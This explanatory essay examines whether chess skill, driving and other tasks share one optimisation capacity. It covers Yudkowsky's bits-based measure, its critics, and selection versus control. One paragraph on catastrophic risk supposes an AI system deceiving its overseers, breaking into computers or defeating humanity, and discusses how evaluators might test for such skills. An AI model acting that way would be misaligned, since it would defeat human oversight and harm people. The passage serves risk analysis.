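# Cross-domain optimisation: whether one capacity drives chess play, driving and other tasks

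## The chess player, the driver and the claim that they share a capacity

Cross-domain optimisation is the ability to bring about preferred outcomes in many different kinds of task. A domain here is a class of tasks with its own rules, inputs and measure of success, such as chess or driving through a city. Optimisation means bringing about outcomes that rank high in some order of preference and would rarely occur by chance. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In a series of essays in 2008, he proposed that intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimisation, so that an intelligent system reaches preferred outcomes in many domains while using few resources. A strong chess player and a good driver each optimise within one domain. Whether they succeed because of something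 they have in common is a separate and harder question.

### Predicting the end without the steps

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is far weaker than either of them. He can only guess the next move by looking for the best move he can find, and he would make the same guess whoever was playing. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is therefore a forecast about how the game will end, not about the moves. He puts most of the probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov. There are an enormous number of these, but the forecast still has content because a draw or a loss would refute it.

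His other example is a visitor to a distant city who gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. The visitor has no idea whether the car will go left, right or straight on at each junction, but he is sure enough of arriving to rely on the lift to catch his flight. He would be just as sure if the friend lived across town and had to make a completely different set of turns. Forecasters ordinarily work forward from the present state of things, but the visitor can predict that the car will reach the airport without needing to know where the trip begins.

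The visitor does need to know that his friend wants him to make the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. Yudkowsky points out that knowing the city is a relation between the friend and the place. That part of the friend's competence might not transfer to another city. If the friend were just as willing and just as good at planning, but had no map and had never visited the city, the visitor would be wise to call a taxi.

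The examples show that someone who knows an agent's goal and competence can predict the outcome without predicting the steps. They don't show why the steps are hard to predict, and the reasons differ. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains the chess case using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't know them, and as a program gets stronger, he becomes surer of the result and less sure of the next move. This combination is called *Vingean uncertainty*. On the airport drive, the visitor can't predict the turns because he lacks a street map. With one, he could probably predict most of them.

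Yudkowsky describes a goal as a preference ordering, which ranks possible outcomes from worse to better. In *Aiming at the Target* (2008), he gives the example A < B ~ C < D ~ E, where B and C are equally good, both are better than A, and D and E are better still. In chess, the ordering is loss < draw < win, and an observer has to know which colour Kasparov is playing to use it. Yudkowsky pictures the outcomes as rings around a bullseye, with the most preferred at the centre. The more capable he thinks someone is, the closer to the centre he expects the outcome to fall. If that person faces a powerful enemy, he may still expect them to lose, but less badly.

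Driving gets the same treatment. Of all the sequences of turns open to a car, a tiny fraction end at the supermarket, and a driver who turned at random would take a very long time to get there. The consequence is what picks out that fraction. If the driver learned that the shelves were empty, the supermarket would occupy the same spot on the street map and there would be no point in going. (The rarity of a good outcome also yields a measure of optimisation, in bits.)

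The philosopher Daniel Dennett had worked out much of this decades earlier. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes an opponent trying to predict a chess computer. The opponent could trace the physics of its circuits or follow the instructions in its program. When both are too complicated, he can ask which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information the computer has. Dennett named this approach the intentional stance. It tries to predict the move itself, and Dennett admitted that it may fail when the observer is worse than the computer at finding good moves. Yudkowsky forecasts only the result, which the observer can still do in that case. Dennett also had a driving example. In *The intentional stance*, an observer overhears one side of a phone call, in which a woman learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and predicts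 from this alone that a car will pull up.

It takes very little for this sort of prediction to work. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, applies the intentional stance to people, clams, a chess computer and a thermostat. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* used the thermostat to argue against Yudkowsky. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. In the commenter's view, there is nothing strange about Kasparov or the driver either, because all three are control systems that at each moment take whatever action brings the goal nearer.

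If a thermostat is predictable in the same way as a chess champion, that kind of predictability cannot show that the champion and the driver share an internal process.

A predictable ending doesn't make something an optimiser. Another commenter brought up pinball, where nobody can calculate the ball's path but everybody knows that it ends in the hole. Others replied that an observer can work out where the ball ends up from the odds on each bounce, but can't work out who wins a chess game from his odds on each of Kasparov's moves unless he also knows that Kasparov is trying to win. The two cases also differ under interference, since a driver who finds a street closed takes another one to the same destination, while a ball that finds the hole blocked comes to rest somewhere else.

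### Three things "the same capacity" can mean

Someone who says that the chess player and the driver have the same capacity may only mean that the same description fits both: each reliably reaches outcomes that rank high in a preference ordering, by steps an observer can't foresee. A stronger reading is that the player chooses a move by the same mental process the driver uses to choose a turn, applied to different material. A third reading is that the same learning ability produced both skills, though they might now work quite differently.

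The readings have different implications for a chess champion who has never driven. If she and a good driver share only a description, her chess skill gives no indication of how well she would drive. If they share a process, improving it through chess would also help her drive. If they share a learning ability, she would drive badly on the first day but improve faster than most people.

Even two drivers in the same town can succeed by different processes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, describe two newcomers to a town in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Alice memorises a separate list of turns for each destination, while Beth studies a map until she knows it by heart. Alice may well be faster on a route she has memorised, and a passenger who only wanted to get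 to the airport could not tell the two drivers apart. The difference would show on a trip to somewhere new, because Beth could work out a route from the map and Alice would have no list to follow.

The separation is easier to see in machines, because engineers know how they built them. Many current systems rest on a neural network, a program that turns an input (a camera image, say) into an output (a steering angle) through a lot of simple arithmetic. Numbers called weights, often billions of them, determine the result. They start out random, so the outputs are useless at first. Training adjusts them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that the network usually receives an input and gives an output, and the training procedure then nudges each weight according to whether it made the correct answer more or less probable. After billions of repetitions,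 the outputs become good.

Unlike supervised learning, reinforcement learning does not need a supply of correct answers. The program acts and receives a score for the outcome, such as a win or a collision. Training then changes the weights so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. With either method, the skill ends up in the weights, and nobody has to write it down as a set of rules.

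Deep Blue, by contrast, judges positions by rules that its programmers largely wrote, and it searches hundreds of millions of moves per second for lines of play that lead to good positions. A driving system might instead use a neural network that learned to steer from recordings of human drivers. The same description fits both systems, since a spectator can predict that Deep Blue will win and a passenger can predict that the car will arrive, without either knowing the steps. But the processes have little in common. Deep Blue has an exact record of the board and compares long sequences of moves before choosing one, while the driving network turns a stream of noisy images into small steering corrections. The two systems also did not get their skills from a single learning ability, because people supplied most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge, while the car's skill came from training on driving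 data.

Neither Deep Blue nor self-driving car software can do the other's job. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Deep Blue could not steer a car to the shop for milk, or even play checkers. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses both systems as examples of narrow AI, which can't act much beyond its intended application.

The shared description can therefore be true when the other two claims are false, although those claims aren't false everywhere. DeepMind's program AlphaGo was the first to beat the best human players at Go, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a variant of its algorithm later broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games. One learning method therefore produced several skills, but each game had its own training run and weights, and a network that had learned only chess was no use at Go.

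### Prediction and steering

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares restate the old idea by dividing the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is bringing about a chosen outcome. They define both by what gets done, whatever the method. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement, makes a comparison with engines. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles both turn some other form of energy into motion, though they have almost nothing in common inside.

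The work is split in two because there is roughly one right way to grade prediction. Suppose that the sky is blue on eight days in ten, and that an AI earns a reward equal to the probability it gave to whatever colour turned up. If it always says 100% blue, it earns 0.8 on average. If it says 80%, it earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so this reward teaches it to exaggerate. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which leaves out the second term, but their conclusion stands.) Now let the reward be the logarithm of the probability. An AI that says "blue" with probability p earns 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 0.8. Logarithms also add, so the total score is the same whether the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground count as one question or two. Developers train AI systems with this score. Since there is only one reality to predict, good predictors with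 the same information tend to converge on the same predictions.

Steering, by contrast, can be judged only against a preference ordering. Two generals on opposite sides may be equally skilled and want opposite things, and a car that ends up at the supermarket counts as a success or a failure depending on whether the driver wanted groceries or a hospital. Yudkowsky and Soares add that much of the skill is nonetheless independent of the destination, since an instructor can teach people to drive without asking where they want to go. That seems right, but it shows only that driving skill carries over from one destination to another, and leaves open whether any of that skill would help in chess.

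The prediction-and-steering definition deliberately leaves open whether different tasks share a process. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, steers chessboards better than any person, and the stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost anyone, yet Yudkowsky and Soares say that the insides of these two and of a human brain have little in common. Elsewhere they suspect that people possess "mental gears that can be reused" in many different situations, which is a claim about processes. They concede in the same place that there is no mature formal theory of generality, so this suspicion is much less well supported than the definition.

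Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticises the pairing itself, accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of folding understanding and acting into one concept, so that any intelligent system becomes a world-shaping agent by definition. It points out that Google Maps predicts commute times but cannot drive your car. The example is a good one, but it is less of a problem for the definition than it seems, because Yudkowsky and Soares's stock market example already allows for a narrow predictor that steers nothing. They expect prediction and steering to go together because very good prediction takes work. A physicist, for example, has to plan experiments and change course when the magnets turn out to be too weak. This is an empirical claim about hard problems, and it could be wrong for easier ones such as predicting traffic.

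*Book Review*, a long and more sympathetic commentary on the book, objects that outside games people do much less deliberate steering than the definition suggests. They mostly act out of habit, and getting better at something largely means improving those habits. If so, the friend who has driven to the airport a hundred times may be doing something closer to Alice's recital of turns than to Kasparov's calculation, and the visitor in the passenger seat couldn't tell the difference.

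The question matters for catastrophic risk because the best-known argument for that risk relies on the chess example. As AI Frontiers summarises it, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that we can be confident a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing how, just as we can be confident that Stockfish will beat any human without knowing its moves. Confidence in Stockfish comes from its record at chess, which nobody treats as evidence that it would be dangerous in a war. If an AI system had a shared capacity, inferring skill in one domain from skill in another would be reasonable. Its growing skill at games, school mathematics or route planning would then be evidence that it could break into computers or deceive its overseers, perhaps before anyone had seen it do either. If its skills are separate, good results on harmless tasks provide little warning and little reassurance, and evaluators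 have to test for each dangerous skill directly. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) that their case needs no theory of how intelligence works, just as one doesn't need a model of a truck's engine to see it coming. But their case does depend on AI acquiring whatever lets humans, and not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, and chess results can't settle whether AI will have that breadth of ability.

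## How optimisation is measured

Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation by how rarely chance alone would produce a result at least as good, a method that works for both a chess game and a drive. He outlined it in *Optimization* (2008) and gave a fuller version in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

### From a ranking to a number of bits

The calculation needs a preference ordering and a way of weighting the possible outcomes, which may be as simple as counting them. Rank every possible outcome from worst to best. Then count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, including that one, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that an outcome picked at random would be at least as good. Minus the logarithm of this share, to base 2, is the optimisation power in bits:

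optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

If one in eight possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, the optimisation measures 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. Each extra bit halves the share, so 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million. This logarithmic scale keeps the numbers manageable when good outcomes are very rare. Yudkowsky says that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

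Only the order of the outcomes matters, not how much better one is than another. An alternative is to measure the average utility an agent achieves, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Yudkowsky rejects this in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) because adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, changes none of its choices, so there is no common scale for comparing two agents that want different things.

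Suppose a driver passes 20 junctions on the way to the airport and can turn left, turn right or go straight on at each. There are 3²⁰ possible routes, or about 3.5 billion. If only one reaches the airport, finding it takes 31.7 bits of optimisation. If 1,000 do, finding one of them takes 21.7 bits. The driver may have followed a route she already knew in both cases. The measure also depends on her preference ordering. If she wants the shortest route, and only one of the 1,000 is the shortest, finding it takes 31.7 bits again.

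For a chess game, the simplest list of outcomes is win, draw and loss. Weighted equally, a win is worth 1.6 bits, a draw 0.6 and a loss nothing, since every outcome is at least as good as a loss. But we could also describe the game as a sequence of 40 moves. Assume for the sake of illustration that the player has 35 options each time and that just one sequence wins. That sequence is worth 205 bits. (In a real game many sequences would usually win, which would bring the figure down.)

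A driver chooses a plan, but the outcome also depends on traffic. A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to compare uncertain plans. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay that reviews several proposed measures, gives the example of five outcomes ranked A < B < C < D < E. One plan has a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another has a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. Which plan is better depends on how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B. If we know each outcome's utility, we can compare the plans by their expected utility, which is the average utility of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

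Yudkowsky's variant for this case counts plans instead of outcomes:

optimisation of a plan = −log₂(plans with at least as high an expected utility ÷ all plans)

If 16 plans out of 1,024 are at least as good as the one chosen, choosing it took 6 bits of optimisation. This measure uses the observer's probabilities, and a better-informed agent may have better ones, in which case the observer will underestimate the agent. Yudkowsky says the main sign of this is that the agent's plans keep turning out better, on average, than the observer expected.

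He doesn't think anyone can calculate these figures exactly for real problems. He offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, much as statisticians treat exact Bayesian updating over all hypotheses.

### The figure depends on the baseline

The chess champion's win scores either 205 bits or 1.6 bits, depending on how we describe what could have happened. The first score is about six times the driver's and the second about a twentieth of it, even though both performances stay the same.

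Even a trivial change in how outcomes are described can change the score. If we list losses by checkmate, by resignation and on time separately, a chess game has five possible outcomes instead of three, and the same win scores 2.3 bits instead of 1.6. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* avoids this by using a default probability distribution, the chance of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. The measure becomes −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. If a win, a draw and a loss each have a default probability of one third, dividing losses into three kinds leaves the win at 1.6 bits.

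We still have to choose the distribution, and none of the options is obviously right. If the default is a driver who does nothing, the car stays at the kerb, so the chance of arriving is zero and the optimisation power is infinite. A default driver who turns at random gives the 31.7 bits above. A visitor who follows the airport signs and finds the place half the time gives 1 bit. For the chess player, we might use a club player who would beat the same opponent once in a thousand games, which makes the win worth about 10 bits.

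Yudkowsky's own examples show the same dependence. Most ways of arranging a Toyota Corolla's roughly 10²⁹ atoms don't produce a vehicle, so the Corolla is extremely rare among them. It is much less rare among working vehicles, some of which would be faster, safer or more economical. He also observes that people tend to take their own ability as the baseline, so they give no credit for a solution that seems obvious to them but would be very hard for a chimpanzee. He thinks this is one reason people said AI had made no progress when programs still did worse than "a village idiot".

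One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world by your standards and one that gives you a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first scores vastly more bits. Surroundings also matter, since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. We could allow for that by assigning tacos a lower probability in the desert, but the commenter points out that working out such probabilities is most of what we wanted the measure to do. The button objection applies to a measure of effort, whereas Yudkowsky set out to measure only how rare an outcome is.

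Another commenter objects that optimisation shouldn't depend on what an observer knows. Someone who understands a program completely can predict its result and won't be surprised by it, so the program would seem to stop being an optimiser. The reply is that the measure uses the surprise he would feel if he believed no optimiser was present. Knowing how the program works doesn't change that surprise, but it doesn't settle what the world would have been like without the program, which determines the baseline.

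Bits of optimisation in chess and in driving are comparable only if someone has first justified a common baseline. Comparisons within one domain are easier. If two drivers set out from the same place for the same airport, and we use the same baseline for both, we can say which of them achieved the rarer result.

### Finding a preference for any behaviour

The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in reply to *Optimization* that we can explain any behaviour as optimising something unless we limit the preferences we consider. For example, 30 coin tosses produce a sequence that had a probability of about one in a billion. A mind that wanted exactly that sequence would count as having exerted 30 bits of optimisation power.

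Yudkowsky's answer is a test based on the length of a message that completely records what happened. The message can start with a description of what some agent wants and how capable it is, if that shortens the rest. For the coin, stating the supposed preference means writing out the whole sequence, which takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the tosses. Claiming that there is a mind takes additional bits, so it makes the message longer.

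If a city has 1,024 equally likely destinations, recording one of a driver's trips takes 10 bits, and recording ten takes 100. If she goes to the airport every time, a message that first describes her goal and competence might use 30 bits for that and almost none for the individual trips. Yudkowsky adds that most things we call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than it takes to observe them several times, and that members of the same class, such as humans, often want similar things. The problem therefore seldom comes up in practice, as Hanson himself had noticed.

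The preferences also have to form a ranking. In evolution, one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Yudkowsky says we can't interpret a system going round such a cycle as optimising.

A shorter message isn't quite enough to justify describing a system by its goals, because an even shorter one may not mention goals. If a coin always lands heads, it is simpler to say so than to say that it wants to land heads. In Yudkowsky's view, talk of optimisation is worthwhile when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its steps but can still predict a narrow outcome. For example, if a street on the way to the airport is closed, we may not know which route the driver will take instead, but we can still predict that the car will reach the airport.

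Yudkowsky says that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* replied that this depends on what an optimiser would have done. If any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right. Similarly, if a chess champion only draws against a beginner, she has done better than a random player would, but the draw is evidence that she wasn't trying to win.

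### Equal scores for unequal work

Another objection is that, if we ignore time and computing power, the best optimiser is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. A computer with a perfect street map could test all 3.5 billion routes and score 31.7 bits, the same as the local driver.

*How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a partial answer. The measure scores only outcomes that occur, so a search for a route scores nothing if it hasn't finished when the plane leaves. Testing every route would take 110 years at one route per second, but a computer testing a billion per second would finish in three and a half seconds and get the full score. The critic replied that exhaustive search would then score differently depending on whether it ran for ten minutes or ten years. His opponent agreed, and said that the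 score belongs to a particular system, with its hardware and available time, rather than to an algorithm in the abstract.

That answers the objection, but if the score belongs to the whole system, we can't tell from it how much of the result came from clever planning and how much from fast hardware.

The same discussion gives a mathematical example in which resources are not the issue. It compares two problems with equal odds of guessing the answer. The first is to find y such that x + y = z, given x and z, which is just subtraction. The second is to make a complicated logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula. If one possible answer in 2¹⁰⁰ is right in each case, solving either problem is worth 100 bits. But a pocket calculator can do the subtraction, while a program that could quickly solve any problem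 of the second kind would revolutionise computing.

A harder problem can score lower than an easier one. A commenter called Toby, replying to *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, compares two tasks that each require producing ten million binary digits. In the first, all neighbouring digits must match, so the only solutions are all zeros and all ones. With 2 solutions out of 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a nice song. Far more sequences meet this requirement, so success scores fewer bits, even though composing a song is much more difficult than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve.

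Yudkowsky replied that producing the uniform string is easy only for somebody who sees the short solution. An agent that submitted random strings to a tester, and heard only "pass" or "fail", would find the uniform string harder to produce than a song. He keeps optimisation power as the basic quantity and would build a separate notion of impressiveness on top of it, which would take account of how easily someone could find a program that solves the problem. Yudkowsky is right about a pass-or-fail tester, but another commenter correctly pointed out that if the tester graded each attempt and the agent could use the grade to adjust its next one, the uniform string would still be much easier to produce than the song.

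Deep Blue's wins could be credited to the machine or to its programmers. The programmers did their work once, but the machine has to find good moves again in every game. Yudkowsky says that an observer who could see how to write such a program would be impressed by the work of writing it, but no more impressed by the hundredth win than by the first. However, optimisation is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the bits from independent wins add up, and a hundred such wins of 1.6 bits each total 160 bits.

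A solution's rarity is also different from its importance. The opening post of *How to measure optimisation power* objects that a solution ten thousand bits harder to find might be only slightly better than what a human would come up with. Others in the thread regard this as a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add very little. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, which takes only one bit to set correctly.

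### Wealth, resources and Hanson's production function

Money also makes unlikely outcomes happen. In reply to *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson said it was unclear what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and power, and a commenter on *Aiming at the Target* asked how Yudkowsky avoided conflating power with intelligence. For example, a visitor who pays for a taxi reaches the airport as reliably as one who knows the roads. Somebody else suggested that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, as when they buy a phone that engineers designed. That explanation fits the taxi example reasonably well, but it means that the bits measure the combined work of the passenger, the driver and whoever built the roads.

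Yudkowsky largely accepts that. A commenter observed that the same person could build far better machines today than in 1900, and hardly anything on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this was why he spoke of optimisation *processes*. Building a nuclear power station requires an economy and a history of science. He wanted a narrower measure for intelligence, and proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Evolution produced the butterfly, which no engineer can build, but it used so much time and material that, on this measure, evolution is stupid by human standards.

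Hanson thought the division made little sense. He recommended that Yudkowsky use what economists call a production function, which describes how a system's output at a task depends on its inputs and design. For a chess program, the inputs might include processor speed, memory and thinking time. We could then ask how much the output rises when one input increases and the others stay the same.

Blind guessing shows why a simple ratio of bits to tries is misleading. A guesser needs about a thousand tries to hit a target of one in 1,024, which is roughly 0.01 bits per try, and about a million tries to hit a target of one in a million, which is 0.00002 bits per try. By this ratio, the same procedure looks 500 times less intelligent on the harder target. A production function would show both results on one curve, with 10 bits at a thousand tries and 20 at a million.

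Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that dividing by total resources was "handwaving". He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. A comparison with blind guessing supports his view. A trillion is close to 2⁴⁰, so the first mind does about as well as a blind guesser that makes one guess per operation. To reach 80 bits, the guesser would need about a trillion times as many guesses, while the second mind needed only twice as many operations as the first.

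Yudkowsky did not accept that production functions solve the problem. They work best when units of a resource are interchangeable and have a price. Two tonnes of steel are worth about twice as much as one, but two copies of an essay are worth little more than one. Market prices don't help measure the intelligence of a whole economy, since the economy sets the prices and may set them stupidly. Similarly, if a mind prefers two units of processing to one of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is really that valuable or the mind is bad at using its processor. He wanted a measure that didn't assume in advance what the system valued or how it divided up its work, and he asked Hanson and other economists how production theory could provide one.

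In the meantime, he was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This is more defensible than the ratio, but it leaves many pairs unranked. A chess program that wins at one second per move may lose to the same opponent at one hour per move, and then neither is simply the better optimiser. A commenter made the related point that we don't know whether a human mind with ten times the memory would do better or be overwhelmed.

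Muehlhauser (2012) describes intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used, on the grounds that an agent that gets the same result with much less computation seems to be optimising more intelligently. This is a good reason to take resources into account, but not a reason to do so by division.

### Later attempts to repair the measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from the hope that somebody could do for optimisation what Claude Shannon did for information when he made it measurable in bits, whatever the message was about. It adds the default distribution and extends Yudkowsky's measure from outcomes to actions by averaging the bits over an action's possible outcomes.

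The average number of bits can favour an action that the agent would rather avoid. Suppose a driver may miss her flight, catch it with a minute to spare or arrive early, with utilities of 0, 9 and 10, and each outcome has a default probability of one third. A route that always gets her there with a minute to spare scores 0.6 bits. A gamble that makes her early half the time and too late the other half averages 0.8 bits, because being early scores 1.6 and missing the flight scores 0. But the safe route has an expected utility of 9, and the gamble only 5. The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it ignores how little she gains by arriving early instead of just in time.

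The essay's measure is meant to use utilities without depending on their arbitrary scale. It subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then takes the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the driver's case, the total is 0 + 9 + 10 = 19 and arriving early contributes 10, so arriving early scores −log₂(10/19), or 0.9 bits. Adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, no longer changes the score.

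The worst outcome now has too much influence. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening changes the value of arriving early from 0.9 bits to 1.6. Under the essay's definition, such an addition moves the score towards Yudkowsky's original one, rather than making it arbitrarily low as the essay claims, but an impossible event shouldn't affect the score at all. The repair also fails in the case that motivated it. With three outcomes, the middle one always scores zero, however close it is to the best, because the worst contributes nothing to the total.

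The essay also examines another approach, by John Wentworth, which converts utilities into a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more probable. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, so an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the average length of the outcome's description. In the essay's version, an outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, so each extra unit of expected utility saves exactly one bit. Doubling all the utilities changes none of the agent's choices but doubles the number of bits it saves, so counting bits here is the same as counting units of utility.

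The essay ends without a satisfactory measure of optimisation. One commenter questions whether such a measure needs utilities at all, since optimisation may just be movement up an ordering of outcomes, and only agents that choose between uncertain prospects may need utilities. On that view, Yudkowsky's original measure is less deficient than it looks. Others had already turned to scores that average performance over many environments, which measure breadth more directly.

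### A common unit and a common cause

Suppose we agreed on a baseline for the airport trip, and three people each scored 31.7 bits. One knew the way, one used a computer that tested every route, and one paid for a taxi. Their scores are equal because the outcomes are equally rare, even though the causes have almost nothing in common. The same behaviour can also produce different scores. The driver who followed a familiar route scored 31.7 bits in a city with one way to the airport and 21.7 bits in a city with a thousand.

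A high score makes luck an unlikely explanation, provided the baseline accurately reflects what luck would produce. It can also show that one performance was better than another in the same task. To compare chess with driving, we might use the same group of people as the baseline for both. A chess player who outperforms 999 in every 1,000 of them scores about 10 bits, as does a driver who does the same. The scores are a fair comparison of how exceptional the two are, but they would be the same whether the group's best drivers were its best chess players or its worst.

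## How choosing a chess move differs from steering a car

A chess player can think through a bad move without playing it, but a driver mostly has to turn the wheel a little further to find out what would happen. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that Yudkowsky's notion of optimisation conflates these two activities.

### Selection and control

Selection means generating candidates, evaluating them and keeping the best. Demski's standard example is a program that tries one solution, gets a score for it and tries another. It can try any candidate at any time, a bad attempt doesn't spoil the next one, and only the final answer counts. Control means steering a single course of events with feedback, without a chance to try alternatives. A heat-seeking missile flies one path, every adjustment affects where it can go next, and the full result comes too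 late to correct the flight. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay, describes how someone with a device that could teleport them anywhere and back could find the same target by selection, trying places until one contained it.

The difference between selection and control affects how we measure optimisation power. In selection, the candidates are on a list, so we can compare the winner with one drawn at random. Only one path ever happens in control, so an observer has to decide what else could have happened, which is why the driver's score on the airport trip depended so heavily on the baseline.

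A controller can contain a search, as a chess program does. The program can't take back its moves, so over a whole game it is a controller, but it chooses each move by examining many possibilities and discarding nearly all of them. Demski thinks putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build powerful controllers. The search happens in a model of the world, and its results can only be as good as the model. Selection can also happen beforehand, as when engineers train a network in simulation to control a robot. The finished network may then act without comparing any alternatives. A search also involves a control problem, because time spent on one candidate is no longer available for another.

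Demski admits that some cases are hard to classify as selection or control. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds has the same options every time, as in selection, but each try costs money, as in control. He suggests that the two terms may describe ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system.

Other researchers reserve the word "optimiser" for systems that select among options. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible plans or actions according to some objective. A chess engine meets this definition, but a missile that follows a formula doesn't. A driver meets it only while comparing options in their head.

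### Returning to a target after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint proposed a definition of an optimising system that doesn't depend on its internal workings. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called its *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it carries on from the new number and arrives at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if you overwrote their data in this way.

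Yudkowsky measures how improbable the result is, whereas Flint looks at how much interference the process can withstand. A bottle cap keeps water in a small part of the space it could occupy, but nothing brings back a drop that gets out, so a capped bottle is not an optimising system. Neither is a billiard table, because moving one rolling ball changes where the balls come to rest.

| System | Selection or control | Recovery from a disturbance | Where recovery fails |
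|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Control over the game, selection at each move | Finds a new plan after an unexpected reply | It is a queen down against a strong opponent |
| Thermostat | Control | Warms the room again after someone opens a window | Heat escapes faster than the boiler supplies it |
| Unattended pinball machine | Neither | The ball still reaches the hole after a nudge | Something blocks the hole |
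| Lane-keeping system | Control | Steers back to the centre after a gust of wind | Snow covers the lane markings |
| Human driver | Control, with selection when comparing routes or gaps in traffic | Takes another street when one is closed | The driver falls asleep |

The pinball machine is an awkward case because its ball ends up in the same place from almost anywhere on the table, much like a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, which Flint counts as a weak optimising system. If a robot in the valley were also programmed to get the ball to the bottom, it could lift the ball over a barrier, and the whole system would withstand more kinds of interference. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, and the driver ranks well above the pinball machine.

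Flint also considers how easily a small change would give a system a new target. A passenger can redirect a driver to the hospital with one sentence, but someone would have to rebuild the pinball machine to change where the ball ends up. A lane-keeping system falls in between. If something pushes the car into the next lane, the system may centre it there. Flint's own driving example is a self-driving car, which might cope if you moved it elsewhere on the road, but not if you altered critical parts of its computer's memory.

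A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that its definition leaves out learning, an agent's ability to steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Unless a definition requires this ability, the reviewer said, bacteria and global warming would count as optimisers alongside AI.

### How a chess engine picks a move

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, each of which has about 30 replies, and so on. The branching diagram of all these continuations is the *game tree*. Looking ahead two moves for each side means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences, and looking ahead five means considering about 590 trillion. An engine can't follow every sequence to the end of the game, so it stops partway and estimates who is winning.

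Stockfish makes this estimate with a small neural network that uses tens of thousands of features chosen by people, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026). The score is in hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, convert a score c into a chance of winning with a standard formula:

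win percentage = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

An advantage of one pawn gives 59%, and an advantage of three pawns gives 75%.

The engine works backwards from these estimates, assuming that it will always choose its best move and that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the engine. *Pruning* avoids most of the computation. Suppose move A leaves the engine with at least a 60% chance whatever the opponent does, and the engine then finds a reply to move B that reduces its chance to 45%. It can drop B without examining the other 29 replies, because this one already makes B worse than A.

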